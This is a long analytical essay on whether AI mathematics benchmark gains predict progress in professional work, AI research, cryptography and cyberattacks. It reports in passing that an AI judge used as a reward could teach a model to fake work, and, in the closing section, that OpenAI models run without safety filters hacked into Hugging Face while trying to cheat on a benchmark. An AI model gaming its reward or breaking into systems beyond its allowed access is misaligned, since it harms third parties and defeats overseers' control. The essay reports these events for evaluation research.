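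Kan and colleagues argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark meant to cover many professions, are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy or from the US government's list of occupations. Many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of a leading model, so their own benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields where expensive AI is most likely to pay, such as chip design and quantitative trading. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it is less helpful for judging whether mathematical skill carries over to work in general, because most people work in other fields.

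GDPx is also much harder. The best score at its launch on 1 November was 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's tasks, but the gap is equivalent to only about six of GDPx's 206 tasks and could easily be chance. Safety filters also lowered the scores by blocking some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. OpenAI stayed first when Kan and colleagues left out those fields and gave partial credit for legal and financial work.

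OpenAI claimed at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). All these results can be right. A firm with many well-defined tasks might reasonably prefer the cheaper model, while Epoch AI might find it more expensive overall because its staff would have to correct the model's mistakes.

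Kan and colleagues add that OpenAI's latest models are very capable but unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples for the models to imitate. They don't test this, but it would help explain how a model could do well at hard problems with definite answers and badly at work that a colleague has to read and use.

### Why mathematics may not carry over

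The statement of a mathematics problem contains everything that matters about the question, and whatever else the solver needs is in published mathematics. An employee relies on a lot that nobody has written down, such as which readers a chart is for or what the client disliked last time. But missing context can't explain every failure. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's charts, yet it failed to infer from them that a good chart leaves things out.

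Goals at work are also often vague. For *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun and engaging. The model first produced an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident explanations of rhythm and word choice that didn't draw on what Auden had said about the poems. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

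Mollick found no major factual errors in the final version and thinks it would have taken people months. He considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In his view, its remaining weaknesses are lapses of taste and judgement, which are harder to describe than simple errors or invented facts. He also admits that it is sometimes difficult to tell whether the model has poor taste or the request was unclear. This is a serious problem for measurement, because an evaluator who avoids unclear requests by spelling out every preference in advance removes part of what the test was meant to measure.

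Other trials went better. When asked to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, the model worked out how to control it by reading the code of two existing apps, and wrote six games on its first try. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and prepared a service that would tell equipment sellers about local government projects before they went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. The games either worked or didn't, but testing the business plan properly would have taken months of dealing with real customers.

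The difficulty of checking professional work also limits how far developers can copy the training that worked for mathematics. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened each piece of work in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human figure of 3.3%. They then gave it the work of two newer models:

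| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it passed two to three times as much work as human graders did. One project shows why. A client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and current agents are weak at using the software this requires.

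If a developer used this judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model might learn to fake its pictures. Lean largely removes this risk in mathematics. The developer might also not notice how little of the improvement carried over to professional work.

However, models can struggle with work that requires a new idea, even when the results are easy to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a better way of training AI and judged each attempt by how well the resulting model performed. They compared the attempts with a human technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. This test covered only one technique, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't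 yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from a separate test, though its researchers call that conclusion tentative because the sample was small.

### The effect of the weakest skill

A simple calculation shows why a large gain in mathematics can have little effect on a job that needs several skills. Suppose an analyst's task succeeds only if the model gets the mathematics right, understands the context and makes sound judgements. If failures in the three are independent, the chance of success is the product of the separate chances. The numbers here are invented:

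| Mathematics | Context | Judgement | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Raising mathematics from 0.80 to 0.98 removes nine tenths of the mathematical errors, yet the model still fails more than half the time. Even perfect mathematics would raise its success rate to only 0.49. Raising judgement from 0.70 to 0.90 removes only two thirds of the errors of judgement, but it increases the success rate slightly more than raising mathematics to 0.98 does.

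Under the same formula, a model that is better at mathematics can succeed less often overall. A model with 0.98 in mathematics, 0.70 in context and 0.60 in judgement succeeds 41% of the time. A model with 0.80 in mathematics makes ten times as many mathematical errors, but with 0.70 in context and 0.80 in judgement it succeeds 45% of the time.

Further gains in mathematics also matter less as models improve at it. In the example, once the probability of getting the mathematics right reaches 0.98, eliminating the last errors adds at most one percentage point to the chance of success, while raising judgement from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about seven. A mathematics score could therefore have been a fair guide to analytical work when models often got the calculations wrong, and still be a poor one now.

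Real failures are rarely independent, since a confusing task may cause errors in all three skills at once. In the extreme case, the model misjudges the context and makes a bad decision on every task where it gets the mathematics wrong. Success would then be 0.70, the level of the weakest skills, and better mathematics would not help. The calculation also leaves out review by colleagues and the ways skills can make up for each other, as when a model notices from an implausible total that it has misunderstood the question. For some jobs, such as writing a simple letter, the calculation would not include mathematics.

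### Professional scores are also rising

The main reply to this evidence is that models are improving quickly at professional work too. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, from 2.5% to 15.8%, which is a rise of about 2 in log-odds. Over a similar period, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 10% to 88%, or by about 4.2 in log-odds. By this rough measure, models advanced about half as far in freelance work as in research mathematics, a much smaller gap than the final scores of 15.8% and 88% suggest. The comparison is only approximate, because the same improvement in a model can raise its score on one benchmark more than on another.

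Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from a better setup. The newer models ran in commercial programming tools with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Claude Fable 5, because it costs more to run, and $50 for the other two. The source of the gain doesn't matter to a client buying finished work, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that the models' own judgement improved.

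Progress in operating a computer is easier to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (February 2026), Hughes and Alexander tested models on 40 complete projects and found that most of the recent models handled the structured tasks well, although overall performance varied considerably between models.

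A model can also be valuable before it can do a whole job alone. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot probably shows the newer model at its most useful, because people could supply the context and judgement it lacked and the result was easy to measure. Another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

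Professionals in at least one field are using such help more and more. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Use is an imperfect sign of value, especially at a company that makes the agents, but researchers probably wouldn't keep increasing their use if the agents' work were mostly worthless.

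The most impressive professional results still tend to come from work that can be reliably checked. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics papers, using the accompanying data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the papers or their appendices, and in 496 it made a calculation more than ten times faster and at least as accurate. The model could check its results against the published numbers, much as a mathematician can check a proof in Lean. It also proposed extensions of the analysis for 923 papers, but an economist has to judge whether those are worthwhile, because comparing them with the published numbers wouldn't show that.

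## Whether progress in mathematics forecasts progress in other fields

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report that AI was speeding up AI research both came out. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the two together spooked many people in the industry. Their alarm makes sense if other fields will follow mathematics. The record since 2024 suggests that many of them do move in the same direction, but the delay varies.

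### Patel's forecast

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. Patel describes it year by year:

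- 2023: models cannot reliably add four-digit numbers.
- 2024: they can barely solve any problems from a high school competition.
- 2025: they win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- Early 2026: they solve open Erdős problems, though perhaps ones that nobody had seriously tried.
- September 2026: they solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours.

The 2024 entry makes progress look slightly faster than it was, because DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof could already solve some olympiad problems that year.

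The argument then goes from checkable tasks to AI research, and from there to everything else. Patel argues that AI research contains gains of the kind models are good at finding, and cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years before they did. Attention, the transformer's central idea, was already in use, so a system that kept combining known ideas might have found the design sooner. This is a single example picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many equally promising combinations would have failed.

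Patel also points to signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

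Even a doubling would fall well short of the forecast. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took a little over six years. Very roughly, progress would have to be three times as fast as METR's central estimate.

One reader of the essay, who uses AI at work every day, objected that they saw nothing like this there. Patel replied that they shouldn't necessarily expect to. Information technology is about 1% of the economy by Patel's figure, and well-defined coding is a small part of that. Patel argued that ordinary jobs will change only after AI has become good at AI research. This argument is consistent, but it means that slow progress in office work cannot count as evidence against the forecast until very late.

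Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty lies in finding measures a model cannot game, and her objection applies to the step from mathematics to AI research. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could arrive at general relativity. This test could show that a model had become better at learning, but not that it could do a nurse's or a manager's job. The final step to every field therefore depends on general methods continuing to spread as they have in the past.

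### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

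The main disagreement in the debate Patel hosted was about a "software-only singularity", not mathematics. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data. Each improvement makes the systems better at AI research, which helps them find the next one. Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence that this loop would run for long.

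Mathematics can say little about that, because a proof mostly requires thought, while an idea about training usually requires an experiment. A standard formula from economics shows why this matters. Let L be the amount of research labour, including AI labour, K the computing power for experiments, and a a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much labour counts:

speed of progress = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ.

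If labour grows a hundredfold and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 100ᵃ times faster. In pure mathematics the exponent a may be close to 1, which would give a speed-up of nearly 100. With a = 0.5 the speed-up is 10, and with a = 0.3 it is only about 4, less than Patel's forecast requires. Nobody knows the value of a for AI research, and it can't be inferred from a large number of new proofs.

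Some of the disagreement will soon be easier to judge. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

### Mathematics and practical work since 2024

The table lists dated results in mathematics alongside METR's time horizon at 50% success and the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the horizon for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), quotes METR's horizon for o3. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons from December 2025 to May 2026. The last horizon comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. The figure for 2024 is an estimate from the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark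 scores.

| Date | Mathematics | Time horizon | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof solves 3 of 6 olympiad problems | About 7 minutes (GPT-4o) | |
| April 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4: near 0% | 1 h 32 min (o3) | |
| July–August 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) | |
| October 2025 | Tier 4: about 10% | | 2.5% |
| December 2025 | Tier 4: 32% (GPT-5.2) | 5.9 h (GPT-5.2) | |
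| February 2026 | | 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) | |
| May–June 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved; Tier 4: 88% (Claude Fable 5) | At least 16 h (Claude Mythos Preview) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved; Tier 4: 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra) | |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | | |

One can measure the lag between mathematics and freelance work by comparing when models reached the same score on a test of each, but the result depends largely on the choice of mathematics test. Models reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index in June 2026 and passed that level on Tier 4 between October and December 2025, so freelance work appears to be six to eight months behind. However, 15.8% on one test has no particular connection to 15.8% on the other. Measured against school contests, where the best models already scored above 90%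 in 2025, freelance work is more than a year behind and has not yet caught up.

Language models improved at software before they improved at research mathematics. When o3 appeared in April 2025, its time horizon was about 23 times GPT-4's, but scores on Tier 4 were still near zero. A forecaster who waited for progress in research mathematics would have missed two years of progress in programming.

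The sudden rise in mathematics scores afterwards is also weak evidence of a sudden change in the models, because steady progress could produce it. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, scores on a very hard test stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. For OpenAI's models, the log-odds of the score rise by about 0.33 per index point, so going from 5% to 88% takes about 15 points. The record on the index has been rising by about 1.2 points a month, so steady progress would cover that in a little over a year. The best Tier 4 score went from near zero to 88% in 14 months.

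The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for freelance work that doesn't use mathematics. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 2 in log-odds in eight months. If that rate continued, the score would pass 50% around January 2027. If half of the rise came from the better tools and larger budgets in the later test, the score would not pass 50% until the middle of 2027. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but both measure freelance work directly.

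Mathematics would be useful as an early indicator only if it improved on forecasts made from a practical measure's own past alone. For the time horizon, there is little room for improvement. Metavert extended METR's trend to project week-long tasks by late 2026, and Faisal reports that models have reached them, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Early in the year, a METR researcher argued in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by December agents would probably succeed at more than half of 24-hour tasks. The trend also barely changed when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, with the estimated doubling time since 2019 going from 195.8 days to 196.5.

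### METR's comparison of fields in 2025

METR tried to measure such lags directly in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and converted models' published scores into time horizons. The calculation assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person t minutes with probability

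c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h/t)),

where c is the chance of guessing correctly, σ is the S-shaped function of Epoch AI's index, and β shows how much harder longer tasks are. With β = 0.6 and no guessing, a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete 35% of 200-minute tasks. When a benchmark published only an overall percentage, METR set β at 0.6 and looked for the value of h that would produce that percentage.

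Contest mathematics, science questions and software all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Operating a computer was far behind, with a horizon around 50 times shorter, but it was improving at a similar rate. METR put it about two years behind. If field B's horizon doubles every d months, the time it needs to reach the horizon that field A has today is

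lag = d × log₂(h_A/h_B).

With d = 4 and a ratio of 50, the lag is 4 × 5.6, or about 23 months. The lag stays the same only if both fields keep doubling at the same rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a field would need more than nine years to make up a factor of 50.

These figures are rough. METR had to estimate human times for several benchmarks, and its researcher Thomas Kwa timed one mathematics set by working through questions himself. The method failed on some tests. Models answered questions about longer videos almost as well as questions about shorter ones, and the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether o1 could do it. METR also warned that people may build benchmarks mainly for fields where they expect progress soon, and that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations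 in the United States, were mostly missing.

The trend implied that the horizon for computer use would grow from about 2 minutes in March 2025 to about 45 minutes in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 that month shows that models had moved well beyond the very short computer tasks of early 2025. It doesn't show whether the trend held, because the 40 minutes per task that OpenAI reports is the model's running time, while the horizon is based on how long a person would take.

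### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time horizon tests. The horizon kept growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but results were much weaker on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

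OpenAI's own data show a similar gap. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in which agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This suggests that human direction still makes a large difference.

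A success rate of 46% puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's real assignments at a little under three hours. METR's horizon of a work week (say 40 hours) is about 14 times longer. At one doubling every 3.6 months, real assignments would be about 14 months behind METR's tasks. This estimate assumes that models improve as fast on the assignments as on the benchmark, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they don't. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam estimates METR-style horizons for the same models from their general capability scores. These estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one measured inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

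Naam's ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Naam discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks are cleaner, and this difference especially affects a horizon measured at 80% success. But a few impossible assignments would matter much less at 50% success, where a large gap remains. Benchmark progress in software, the field closest to mathematics in this respect, has therefore not carried over to software companies' own research with a fixed delay.

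### Unevenness within mathematics

Language models have not mastered all of mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite algebraic structure that mathematicians had long been unsure existed. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive, but did not think that models were better than people at every part of mathematics. If they were, he argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), their speed would have let them produce many more results.

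Gowers noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems solved by models, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, were settled by counterexamples. But it is hard to define a counterexample precisely. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The negation of this theorem is that for every number N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Vinogradov's theorem supplies an N for which this fails, so by a literal definition it is a counterexample, though nobody would call it one. The difference is that the hard part of a typical counterexample is finding a strange object, while the hard part of Vinogradov's theorem is making an argument that covers every large odd number.

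Gowers expected these observations to become outdated quickly, and they have. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which is much closer to a flood. In November a model settled the Riemann hypothesis with a proof, not a counterexample, although a mathematician had guided it for months.

The First Proof project tests models on research problems that working mathematicians choose. For the second round, in June 2026, expert graders met at Harvard for two days and accepted a proof if it would have needed only minor revisions for publication in a journal. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. The best system solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model, but could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck.

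GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so models of that generation were better at producing correct research-level answers than at writing proofs that experts would accept. Ten problems are too few to measure the difference well. The systems were good at finding obscure references and at applying familiar techniques for longer than a person would. For one problem, the system carried out a strategy that the people who posed the problem had considered too tedious. The systems also produced a lot of worthless text, which the graders had to read.

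In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt argued on an Epoch AI podcast that AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time. Later results don't refute this, because a model can solve famous problems and still be poor at other things mathematicians do. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solved problems are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

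The number of solved problems was a good proxy for progress in mathematics when people did all the solving, because a person usually had to understand a subject deeply to settle its hardest problem, and could then explain the solution to others. A model can now produce the solution without giving mathematicians the same understanding. If solved problems are an unreliable measure of progress in mathematics, they are even less certain as a measure of progress in law or management.

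### What checkability explains

Checkable answers help models both in training, where they supply the reward, and in use, where they let a system choose among many attempts at a problem. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a system with a reliable checker has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding a correct answer in 300 attempts. Without a checker, a system that picks one of those attempts at random succeeds only 1% of the time.

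This helps to explain why enormous amounts of computing are so effective in mathematics. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours. Patel suggested that such expensive runs show what ordinary models will be able to do a few years later. This may be right for mathematics, but extra attempts help much less in a job where nobody can reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one. An equally expensive run in such a job is therefore a poorer guide to what ordinary models will later be able to do.

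METR found a related effect in software, where agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole and not only by automatic tests. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the tests leave out.

But checkability alone doesn't explain the order in which fields advance. A script grades the computer-use benchmark OSWorld much as tests grade code, yet in 2025 models could complete far longer tasks in programming than in computer use. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor vision and control held the models back, and better grading alone would not have fixed that.

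Checkability also can't easily explain why agents do better on some of OpenAI's research tasks than on others. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Engineers can test whether inference code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. The inference tasks may require more knowledge of a large system, or more interdependent decisions. Lean can likewise check a long proof as strictly as a counterexample, so a difference in checking cannot be why counterexamples came first.

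Even the size of the lag may stay unknown for work that is hard to check. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to judge each result, and they may disagree. For a choice such as which research direction to pursue, the right answer may not be clear for years.

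## What mathematical scores can say about dangerous capabilities

People who assess the risks of AI want to know whether a model could help somebody break encryption, attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Direct tests of these abilities are slow, expensive and sometimes hazardous, while mathematics scores cost little and are usually already available. Relying on those scores instead can lead assessors to conclude wrongly that a model that fails at advanced mathematics cannot do much harm, or that one that excels at it is dangerous in every domain.

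A rough calculation shows how common these errors might be. The median rank correlation between benchmarks of different categories was 0.68 in Epoch AI's data. Suppose a dangerous skill correlates with mathematics equally strongly and the scores follow a bell curve. A model one standard deviation below average in mathematics then has about an 18% chance of being above average in the dangerous skill, and the reverse error is equally likely for a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics. Underestimating the danger is more serious because it may lead to the release of a harmful model without adequate safeguards, while overestimating it may lead to an unnecessary test or restriction.

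Mathematical scores can both understate and overstate dangerous capabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 solved hardly any of the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, yet the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to represent the frontier as of November 2025 on its long simulated cyberattacks. AlphaProof solved olympiad problems but could not have carried out a cyberattack.

### Cryptography

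Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A fast method for solving one of them would break the encryption that relies on it, so mathematical ability and dangerous ability largely overlap in cryptography. A mathematics score should therefore be more informative about dangerous capabilities there than in any other domain.

The first prominent results came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targets AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but works only on a version that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

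Results on lattice cryptography followed on 30 November. Several new standards meant to resist quantum computers are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To save space, these standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the lattices get larger.

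CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why this does not break the standards. If n is the size of each structured component and their number is fixed, the running time is n^(c × log n) for some constant c. With logarithms to base 2, this equals 2^(c × (log₂ n)²). Suppose, to illustrate, that c is 16 and an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps:

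| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |

The new attack eventually outperforms the older one, but only at sizes where neither is practical. The main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and gain security by using more components. According to CIRG, breaking even their smallest versions with the new attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support.

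The discoveries announced a few days later are more worrying. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a faulty program will not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to the lattice results. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) had reported on 2 December that, according to US agencies, the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster, starting with high-risk systems.

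A mathematics score would have been a reasonable warning of attacks like those on HAWK and AES, but outsiders cannot check whether benchmark scores rose before the ability to break cryptography did. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in June, and the attacks appeared in July. However, Anthropic found them with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the companies have not disclosed exactly when they made the December discoveries.

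Even a perfect mathematics score would not show which systems are at risk. The lattice algorithm is a striking theorem with no immediate practical use, while the December discoveries led two companies to bring forward their own switch to new cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Identifying the weak systems requires having models attack them, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by testing unreleased models this way.

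Failed attacks are informative too. Anthropic told the reviewers that it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure, and asks AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the system is strong or because nobody tried very hard.

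### Cybersecurity

A cyberattacker looks for a mistake in a program, works out how to exploit it, and often has to combine several to reach a valuable system. Most attacks do not involve breaking the mathematics of encryption. The work is closer to software engineering than to proving theorems, although it also requires long chains of exact reasoning.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a comparison of mathematics and cyber scores. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. It tested models on three sets of school competition problems, whose average is given here, as well as on science, software and cybersecurity. All scores are percentages:

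| Model | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond (science) | PortBench (software) | CTF Archive Diamond (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.4 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.7 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.3 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 21.4 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the fix for each. The model must build the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of 16 signs of success it achieves, such as running its own code on the target. Claude Mythos Preview scored almost three times as high as GLM-5.2, although their mathematics scores differ by a tenth of a point. The difference in mathematics scores is smaller than the effect of the prompt's wording, since scores were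 5–10% lower when CAISI left out instructions recommended by GLM-5.2's developer.

School competitions are saturated, so a harder mathematics test such as FrontierMath might have separated the models better. PortBench, a hard software test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, already does, and it ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so this is suggestive, though not strong, evidence that software tests are the better proxy. The two cyber tests don't produce identical rankings either. GPT-5.5 leads on CTF Archive, a set of hacking challenges, but trails by 16.5 points on ExploitBench.

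The most serious test of these predictions came by accident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. OpenAI had run the models without the filters that normally block high-risk activity, so that it could measure their maximum capabilities. The only network access it had given them was to a service for installing software packages.

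*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that earlier tests had shown leading models could carry out such an attack. AISI found that both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover new vulnerabilities in widely used software. Barry wrote after the break-in, when it is easy to pick out tests whose results fit what happened, and did not compare those results with general scores.

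Some warnings did come earlier. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends in April. On 11 June, almost six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's abilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

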